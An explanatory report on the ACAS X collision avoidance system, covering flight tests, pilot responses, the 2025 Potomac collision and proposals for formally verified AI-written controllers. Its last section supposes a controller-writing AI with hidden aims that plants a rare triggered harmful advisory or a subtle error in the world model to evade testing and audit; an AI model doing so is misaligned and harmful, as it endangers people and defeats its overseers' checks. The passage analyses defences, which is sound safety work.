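Until the standard is finished and regulators accept it, a manufacturer that wanted to replace the ACAS Xu tables with networks would have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on much of the evidence. ACAS Xu would be unusually easy because engineers can compare the network with the table. A camera-based traffic detector has no such table, since no one can list the right answer for every image it might receive.

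## Evidence from flight tests, pilots and accidents

Much less evidence about ACAS X comes from real flights than from simulation, because no airline uses the system yet. The evidence from flights consists of tests with planned encounters, recordings of how pilots respond to TCAS II, and the investigation of a 2025 collision near Washington, in which the airliner was too low for its collision avoidance system to give instructions.

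### Flight tests

The ninth tuned version of the airliner logic went to flight tests in August 2013. According to an FAA presentation, the developers tuned only later versions for altimeter bias and for the satellite-derived positions that aircraft broadcast. In simulation, the versions in the presentation alerted in 61 to 85 percent as many encounters as TCAS II. The flight tests probably did not prompt the work on altimeter bias, because simulation had shown in 2010 how much the bias mattered.

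NASA flew an early ACAS Xu in 2014 on Ikhana, its research version of the Predator B. Aviation Today (2017) reported that Northrop Grumman later led a series of Xu tests at Mojave, California, with the FAA and ACSS, a maker of collision avoidance equipment. Staff from Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had developed the algorithms, took part.

ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, has also been tested in flight. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes a NASA series that ended in October 2023 and used two crewed helicopters, with a modified Sikorsky S-76B as the ownship. In a separate project for the FAA, the avionics company Sagetech held three test events. Each included planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport to see how well the equipment tracked ordinary traffic. Sagetech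 gave its results and recommendations to the RTCA committees that write the standards.

These tests are small. One NASA series on detect-and-avoid equipment for drones flew a little over 200 encounters in eight weeks. In the US encounter model, about one in 321 close encounters ends in an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. If 200 test encounters were like those in the model, the chance of seeing no NMAC would be (320/321)²⁰⁰, or 54 percent, even without such a system.

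Engineers can plan more dangerous encounters. If all 200 would have ended in an NMAC without the system, and none did with it, the risk ratio p would very probably be below the value that solves

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is 1.5 percent. That would be good evidence that the system works in encounters of that kind.

Comparing two good systems takes far more flying. At the risk ratios EUROCONTROL found in simulation, 4.9 percent for TCAS II and 3.7 percent for ACAS Xa, 200 such encounters would produce about ten NMACs with TCAS II and seven with ACAS Xa. The standard error of the difference would be about four. The expected difference would reach two standard errors after roughly 2,300 encounters with each system, which is about 21 months of flying per system at the pace of the NASA series. In practice, test crews keep a safe margin between the aircraft, so engineers have to infer what would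 have happened without that margin.

Flight tests are better suited to checking the simulator. Engineers can compare the tracker's errors, the delay before the aircraft moves and the timing of each advisory with the simulator's predictions. If they match, the results from millions of simulated encounters become more credible. But the engineers choose the encounters, so a test is unlikely to reveal a failure nobody has thought of, such as the tail chase Bak and Tran found in the prototype networks.

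### How pilots respond to advisories

In recordings of TCAS II advisories in the Boston area from 2005 and 2006, only 13 percent of pilots responded as quickly and as strongly as the main simulations assume. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and 24 percent moved in the wrong direction.

A slow response can eliminate most of the separation that an advisory should provide. If a level aircraft receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who responds as assumed gains about 460 feet. A pilot who waits ten seconds and climbs at half the advised rate gains about 180 feet, which may not be enough if the altimeters are slightly wrong, and one who descends loses separation.

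If the pilots of two equipped aircraft responded independently and at the Boston rates, both would respond as assumed in less than 2 percent of encounters, and at least one would move the wrong way in 42 percent.

These percentages probably overstate the danger. Most advisories occur when the aircraft are not going to collide, and a pilot who can see the other aircraft may have judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. In a larger set of 36,689 TCAS II advisories recorded around five US terminal areas, about 65 percent involved aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, the normal and legal separation between an aircraft flying on instruments and one flying by sight. Pilots who often hear unnecessary advisories have some reason to doubt the next one. The recordings cannot show whether they would respond better in a real emergency.

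EUROCONTROL's case for accepting the extra risk from ACAS Xa at some altitudes holds only if more than about one pilot in 18 does not follow an advisory. In the Boston data, about one in four moved the wrong way, which supports the case. The comparison is imperfect because EUROCONTROL simulated pilots who did not respond at all, and flying the opposite of an advisory is more dangerous than ignoring it.

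All these recordings come from TCAS II. Pilots might trust ACAS Xa more because it alerts less often. But in EUROCONTROL's replay of radar data, ACAS Xa gave little or no warning before a resolution advisory against an unequipped intruder more often than TCAS II did, which could slow pilots' responses. Airline recordings cannot show how pilots respond to ACAS Xa until crews fly with it.

NASA has also studied pilots using other versions of ACAS X. In one experiment, 16 active-duty drone pilots each flew four simulated missions of about 45 minutes and responded manually to guidance from ACAS Xu, while retired controllers managed the simulated traffic. NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023) describes a similar project with ACAS Xr, intended to inform standards for new kinds of aircraft. Starting about 90 seconds ahead, ACAS Xr suggests how to stay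 clear of traffic before an instruction becomes necessary. The responses of drone and helicopter pilots who get this much warning are weak evidence of how airline crews will respond to ACAS Xa.

### No airline service to monitor

Airlines do not use ACAS Xa yet, so there is no monitoring of it in airline service. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that Cam Morast, a product manager at ACSS, does not expect airlines to adopt it until between 2035 and 2040. The FAA in effect requires ACAS Xa only on aircraft with a completely new type certificate, so a manufacturer that updates an existing design can keep TCAS II.

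ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and ACAS Xr around 2029. The first long service record for ACAS X may therefore come from drones, which can receive turn advisories, unlike airliners.

Even after airlines adopt ACAS Xa, accident counts will be of little use for judging whether it is safer than TCAS II. EUROCONTROL estimated that Europe would have one mid-air collision every ten years with TCAS II. At that rate, a system that cut the risk by a fifth would raise the interval to twelve and a half years, and this change would be too small to detect within a working lifetime. Useful monitoring would have to count more frequent events, such as reversals, unnecessary advisories and pilots' failures to comply.

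### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 airliner, over the Potomac River about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) puts much of the blame on a helicopter route that passed directly beneath an approach path, and on the FAA's failure to act on repeated close encounters there.

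The airliner was one of five approaching from the south in the dark. According to the NTSB (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew about it, and the instructor pilot replied that they had the traffic in sight. He asked for visual separation, which makes the crew responsible for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft, and the controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. A blocked transmission kept the crew from hearing part of that instruction. They were wearing night vision goggles and flying above the route's published altitude, and the helicopter had no built-in traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

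The airliner carried TCAS II, which tracked the helicopter through its transponder. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, NTSB investigator Wagner (2026) reports that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. No resolution advisory followed, and the equipment was working as designed.

### Why there was no instruction to manoeuvre

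TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Wagner explains these limits, called inhibits, as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts, since aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other safely. An instruction to descend could also be dangerous that close to the ground.

The aircraft collided at about 300 feet. TCAS II inhibits resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent, and an airliner descending at a typical 700 feet per minute takes about 50 seconds to go from 900 feet to 300. Just above the 900-foot limit, TCAS II normally issues an advisory only about 15 seconds before the closest approach. Fifteen seconds before the collision, an airliner descending at that rate would have been at roughly 475 feet, far below the limit.

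ACAS Xa has the same inhibits, so it would not have issued a resolution advisory either, according to FlightGlobal's report on the July 2025 NTSB hearing.

### Simulations of the accident

Engineers simulated the accident with different equipment. Wagner and FlightGlobal give the results for ACAS X. Investigators also tested an alerting display based on ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their satellite-derived positions. Most aircraft near busy US airports must send these broadcasts (ADS-B Out) but need not carry equipment to receive them (ADS-B In). Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, an article for AVweb, gives the warning times for such a display on each aircraft.

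| Simulated equipment | Alert before the collision (seconds) | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II on the airliner, as installed | About 20 | – |
| ACAS Xa on the airliner, present inhibits | About 28 | – |
| ACAS Xa on the airliner, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | – | More than 90% |
| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter, airliner unchanged | 73 | More than 50% |
| ADS-B In display with alerts on the airliner | 59 | – |
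| ADS-B In display with alerts on the helicopter | 48 | – |

The extra eight seconds from ACAS Xa would have given the airliner's crew more time to look for the helicopter, but airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The large improvement came from lowering the inhibits.

A single replay of the accident either ends in an NMAC or does not, so the two percentages must come from many variations, perhaps with different pilot responses or sensor errors. Wagner does not describe the variations or say how many there were. The 90 percent figure also measures only the benefit of lower inhibits. Allowing advisories down to 300 feet would interrupt some safe landings and leave pilots little height to recover from a wrong instruction.

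The result for ACAS Xr depends on an unfinished system. Its first alert, 73 seconds before the collision, might not have helped by itself, because the helicopter crew already believed they could see the airliner and may have been looking at a different aircraft. The reduction in risk presumably depends partly on the crew following the system's later instructions. Even so, the helicopter's ability to avoid the airliner without any change to the airliner's equipment would be useful.

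The ADS-B In results do not show how ACAS X would have performed. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the helicopter was not broadcasting its position. A receiver on the airliner would therefore have had to get the position from ground stations, which also send traffic information. The display would have warned the pilots earlier than TCAS II did, but they would have had to choose the manoeuvre themselves.

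### Where designers switch the policy off

The inhibits are hand-set rules that override the table. Below the inhibit altitude, the software in effect adds an infinite cost to every resolution advisory, so the system issues none, whatever the table contains. Even with a better encounter model or a finer grid, it would issue no resolution advisories there.

The proofs also do not account for height above the ground. Jeannin and colleagues left out the costs that the software adds in flight, so their result for a given state is the same at 300 feet as at 30,000, even though the aircraft cannot issue the advisory at 300 feet. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks have the same gap, because height above the ground is not one of the networks' inputs.

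An average risk ratio can hide the gap as well. Suppose that 2 percent of all NMAC risk lies below the inhibit altitude, where the system prevents none of it, and that the system leaves 4 percent of the risk everywhere else. The overall risk ratio is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.04, or 5.9 percent, which is low even though the system gives no protection in the low-altitude encounters. The 2 percent is invented, and a traffic advisory might prevent some of these NMACs, but the calculation shows why safety figures need to be broken down by altitude.

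The designers set the inhibits because they judged that instructions near the ground would do more harm than good, and for most landings they may be right. But they made that judgement for TCAS II and carried it over to ACAS Xa. Because ACAS Xa issues fewer unnecessary advisories and tracks aircraft more accurately, the best altitude limit may now be lower.

### Recommendations and the FAA's replies

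The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the altitudes below which ACAS Xa inhibits traffic and resolution advisories. If it could, the board wanted the FAA to require the new limits on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. This request complements the board's recommendation to install ACAS X on new and existing airliners, because ACAS X with the present limits would not have issued an instruction in this accident.

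The board also wants all helicopters in Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, to carry ACAS Xr once RTCA has published the standard. It recommends that spoken traffic advisories include the intruder's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending. Display symbols would show which way the intruder is heading.

According to Ryan, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable by September 2026. One of these was on ADS-B In, where the FAA had not said whether it would propose a rule. Public accounts of the dispute do not include the FAA's replies on ACAS X or the inhibits. The FAA has reviewed helicopter routes in four major cities and is reviewing those in six more. It has also stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, which addresses the Washington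 accident more directly than new avionics could in the next few years.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills would force the FAA to do more. One of them, the ROTOR Act, would mandate ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is now required, and would require an FAA action plan for ACAS X. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, but it failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

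The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in March 2026. The House Armed Services Committee summarises it in *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The FAA would have to study lowering the altitudes below which ACAS Xa inhibits alerts, including the effect on pilots and controllers during busy phases of flight. A committee would have a year to recommend how to require ACAS Xa on airliners. The FAA would then have 18 months to propose a rule and another 18 to issue it, so the final rule could come four years after the committee starts work. The deadlines for installation would be later.

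The NTSB objected that the bill only requires the committee to consider the study of lower inhibits, while the board wants the FAA to require lower inhibits if they prove safe. It also pointed out that the committee would have no NTSB member.

On 17 November 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle that includes an ADS-B In requirement, but they had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Those rules were still unsettled in December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, and neither bill had become law. The announcement focused on ADS-B In, and it is unclear what the final bill will require for ACAS X or its inhibits.

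## What the case is taken to show about controllers written by AI

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to do what dynamic programming did for ACAS X. For example, an AI system would write a controller for a power grid instead of running the grid itself, and people would check the controller before using it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which used advanced AI for three jobs: helping to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a definition of safety, searching for proofs, and training a neural network that is easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would accept or reject the result.

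Dalrymple contrasted this with testing an AI system on a finite list of questions, which can reveal a fault but gives little confidence that there are no others. Testing with simulated encounters has the same weakness.

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. The second version of the plan, set out in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also concedes that an international consensus on using such checks for powerful AI has become less likely.

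*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the related idea of turning part of what a machine learning system knows into verified code. The code would have only some of the system's abilities, which would also limit the harm it could do. A physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Choosing a collision avoidance advisory is more like steering the rocket, because the ACAS Xa threat logic uses five quantities and selects from a short list of advisories.

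In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code. His team then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. He also argued that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

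### How far ACAS X matches the proposal

Researchers call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

| Part | Nearest equivalent in ACAS X | Where the match fails |
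|---|---|---|
| World model | The Markov decision process for aircraft, pilots and sensors | It leaves out some real behaviour, such as pilots who fly the opposite of an advisory |
| Safety specification | The cost function | It weighs collisions against alerts and sets no limit on either |
| Verifier | Proofs and exhaustive checks on the tables | Researchers applied them to early versions, and the approvals rested mainly on simulation |

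The cost function is the weakest match, because a specification rules some controllers out, whereas a cost function only ranks them, so there is always a best one, however bad it is. Suppose the designers had given an NMAC a cost of 1 and an alert a cost of 1.01. An alert can't lower the expected cost of an NMAC by more than 1, so the optimal policy would be never to alert. The program would correctly identify this policy as optimal, although it prevents no collisions.

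Ammann gives an example of a real specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For ACAS X, it could be a limit on the risk ratio:

Pr(NMAC with the system) ≤ 0.05 · Pr(NMAC without it)

Based on EUROCONTROL's simulations, ACAS Xa would meet this limit when pilots follow its advisories. But the simulations only estimate the ratio, and a limit on an average would not rule out a rare failure like the tail chase Bak and Tran found.

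Dalrymple wanted a stronger guarantee that would hold for every plausible starting condition. The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues are closer to this, but no table can satisfy them in every state, so a specification of this kind must also define which starting states the controller has to handle.

### The argument from precedent

Bianco makes the clearest published case for treating ACAS X as a template, in an article that the International Federation of Airworthiness republished. He argues that ACAS X was accepted because it acts only as a last resort, briefly and through a human pilot, because the rules acknowledge that it is limited by its dependence on the other aircraft's transponder, and because its verification took years.

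Bianco wants regulators to hold new systems to the same standard. His main example is SMART, a traffic management program. In May 2026, the FAA was about to buy it and planned to start using it that September. He contrasts that schedule with the 15 years spent on ACAS X. He also argues that the lack of public controversy about ACAS X shows that the work was done properly, but a simpler explanation is that no airline uses it yet.

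Bianco's argument is about aviation. Extended to controllers written by AI, it would run as follows:

1. A computer, not a person, chose the advisories in the ACAS X tables.
2. Engineers checked the tables well enough to justify relying on them.
3. Regulators accepted the tables because of those checks.
4. Controllers written by AI will resemble the tables in the ways that made the checks possible.
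5. Regulators can therefore accept controllers written by AI after similar checks.

The first premise is true, but people made more of the decisions than it implies. They wrote the model, retuned the costs over nine rounds and added rules by hand, including the ban on resolution advisories near the ground.

The second is only partly established. The checks found and removed many faults, and the simulations favour ACAS Xa overall, but there is no record of airline use to confirm these results.

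The third is true of the standard, but not yet of any product. Regulators also accepted particular tables, not a general method for approving any tables the program computed later.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the checks relied on several features that other controllers may not have.

Programs could read every entry in the ACAS X tables because the state space is small. A controller with many more variables would have too many states for that. A proof can avoid checking the states one by one, but Ammann warns that a conventional proof may not be feasible for a neural network that controls a power grid.

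The dynamics of aircraft are well known. An aircraft can't change its position or speed abruptly, so a few equations limit where it can be ten seconds later. Supply chains and clinical trials, two of the applications that Dalrymple suggested, depend much more on how people and organisations behave. Even in ACAS X, the pilot is the least predictable part of the model.

Decades of radar recordings of air traffic let engineers build realistic encounters and compare the model with real flights. A controller for a new kind of machine would have no such record, and recordings made under an old controller may not show how people will respond to a new one.

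ACAS X is a last resort, because air traffic controllers and airspace rules usually keep aircraft apart without it. The FAA therefore tolerates somewhat more frequent failures than it otherwise would. A system that balances an electricity grid, by contrast, acts all the time, and its mistakes take effect unless there is a separate backup.

The ACAS X tables change only with a new edition of the standard, so evidence about a table stays valid while that table is in use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes agents that keep refining their model of the world and verify their behaviour as they learn. Such agents might correct a mistaken model sooner, but every change could invalidate an earlier proof.

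Determinism makes tests of a policy repeatable, but it doesn't show that the policy is good. The prototype ACAS Xu networks were deterministic and still caused NMACs in simulation. Some people in the industry nonetheless think a fixed policy is enough to fit machine learning into existing certification. A speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* pointed out that his industry's systems learn only on the ground and are deterministic once installed.

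FAA research also treats the question as open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* calls for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for significant advances in methods of assurance. When the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), it was still studying how to assure a machine learning system that aligns aircraft with the runway. "DAL A" means software Level A, one level above that required for ACAS Xa.

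### Whether a model of the world can be good enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly object to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. He also doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

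ACAS X gives this objection some support. The first policy issued no alerts in the last five seconds because of its assumption about how quickly pilots respond, and a verifier that used the same model would not have detected the problem.

Steve Omohundro, an advocate of verified AI, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering already has its own formal models. This does little to answer the problem in ACAS X, which was an inadequate assumption about pilots even though the physics was adequate.

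His stronger reply is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not have to verify every possible system. An untrusted AI could then deliver a design or a control action with a proof, and a trusted system could check the proof with little effort. The designers of ACAS X made a similar choice when they put a table in the aircraft, although they did it mainly for performance and ease of development.

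Another participant objected that some harms are too hard to specify. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to describe that server and everything else the program might affect.

ACAS X is more like the motors, because it can only issue advisories and its main safety condition is the distance between two aircraft. But a climb that avoids one aircraft may lead towards a third, and the proofs for two aircraft don't cover that case.

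In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a speaker who maintains a widely used software testing tool argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers study the possible threats directly. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to require a proof that a DNA synthesis machine's products are safe for humans. He thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

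Moving the problem to the model can still help if the model is easier to test than the controller. Engineers can compare the assumed five-second delay with recordings of real pilots, and those recordings showed that the assumption was too optimistic. Nobody can make a similar comparison for every effect of a new piece of DNA, so the objection is much stronger for biology than for collision avoidance.

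Ammann accepts that trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions. Her programme funds monitors that check during operation whether events still fit the model, and tools to help people find hidden assumptions.

The same speaker welcomes verified software written by AI but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will keep using it for those. He also thinks a tool can easily become an agent, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry that action out automatically and repeat. ACAS X is not evidence against either point, because dynamic programming happened to suit its problem and a finished table can't take on new tasks.

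### If the synthesizer had aims of its own

The program that computed the ACAS X tables has no aims, and anyone with the same model, cost function and software can repeat its calculation and compare the tables. The developers therefore had to look for mistakes, but they did not have to consider whether the program was deliberately working against the interests of the policy's users.

Even a program without aims can behave in unintended ways if its costs are badly chosen. The split advisories that von Essen and Giannakopoulou found may be an example, since two alerts cost slightly less than one reversal. But engineers can trace such a flaw to the published costs and fix it. An AI system that writes controllers might have acquired undocumented aims in training, and it might know how people will test its work. Ammann assumes that people can use AI agents without trusting them blindly, though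 she adds that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

Simulation is weak evidence of safety when the AI that wrote the controller may be hostile. If the AI hid a harmful advisory in states that arise in one encounter in a billion, a study of ten million encounters, the size of the larger test of the ACAS Xu networks, would miss it 99 percent of the time. A fault that rare might be tolerable if it were accidental, but someone who knew the trigger for a planted one could deliberately fly a path that set it off.

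A checker would therefore have to cover every state. One way is to require the synthesizer to supply a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. For a table, the certificate could be a list of numbers Vₖ(s), each claiming that the probability of a collision from state s with k steps left is no higher than that. The checker sets V₀ to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and then tests in every state whether

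Vₖ(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here a is the advisory in the table, and T gives the probability of each next state, as in the Bellman equation. In the earlier worked example with an alert cost of 0.05, the table alerts at separations of 0 and 1. The synthesizer could supply upper bounds on the collision probability of 0.25 from h = 0 with one step left, 0.0625 with two, and zero from the other states. For two steps, the checker calculates 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.0625 and accepts the bound. It would reject a bound of 0.05. The check does not depend on who or what produced the table.

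The specification may still leave the synthesizer many policies to choose from. The two-step example has 64 possible policies, since the system can wait or alert in each of three states at each of two steps. Suppose the specification limits the probability of a collision to 12.5 percent from every state with two steps left. Then 24 policies pass, including one that always alerts, even when the aircraft are safely apart. A synthesizer with aims of its own could choose whichever of the 24 best served those aims.

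The cost function makes a poor safety specification, but it is useful for limiting which policies the synthesizer can return. If the checker also requires every advisory to have the lowest cost under the Bellman equation, only one of the 64 policies passes. For larger problems, where nobody can compute the optimal policy, the checker would have to accept any policy close enough to the best, which would again leave the synthesizer some choice.

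People would also have to protect the model and the specification from the synthesizer. If the model contained the false assumption that pilots respond instantly, a dangerous table could pass every check. In both versions of the ARIA plan, AI helps write the model and the specification, so Dalrymple required human teams to audit the models and wanted them written in a language people can understand. The ACAS X planning model is short enough for an expert to read in full. A model of a national power grid would be far longer, so an auditor could more easily overlook a small, deliberate error.

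Ammann points out that the proof must also be about the system in use. A checksum can show that the aircraft carries the table that passed the check, but it does not cover the costs the software adds in flight, which Jeannin and colleagues left out of their comparison. With an untrusted synthesizer, the checker would have to include those costs. Otherwise, the synthesizer could produce a table that becomes dangerous only after the software adds them.
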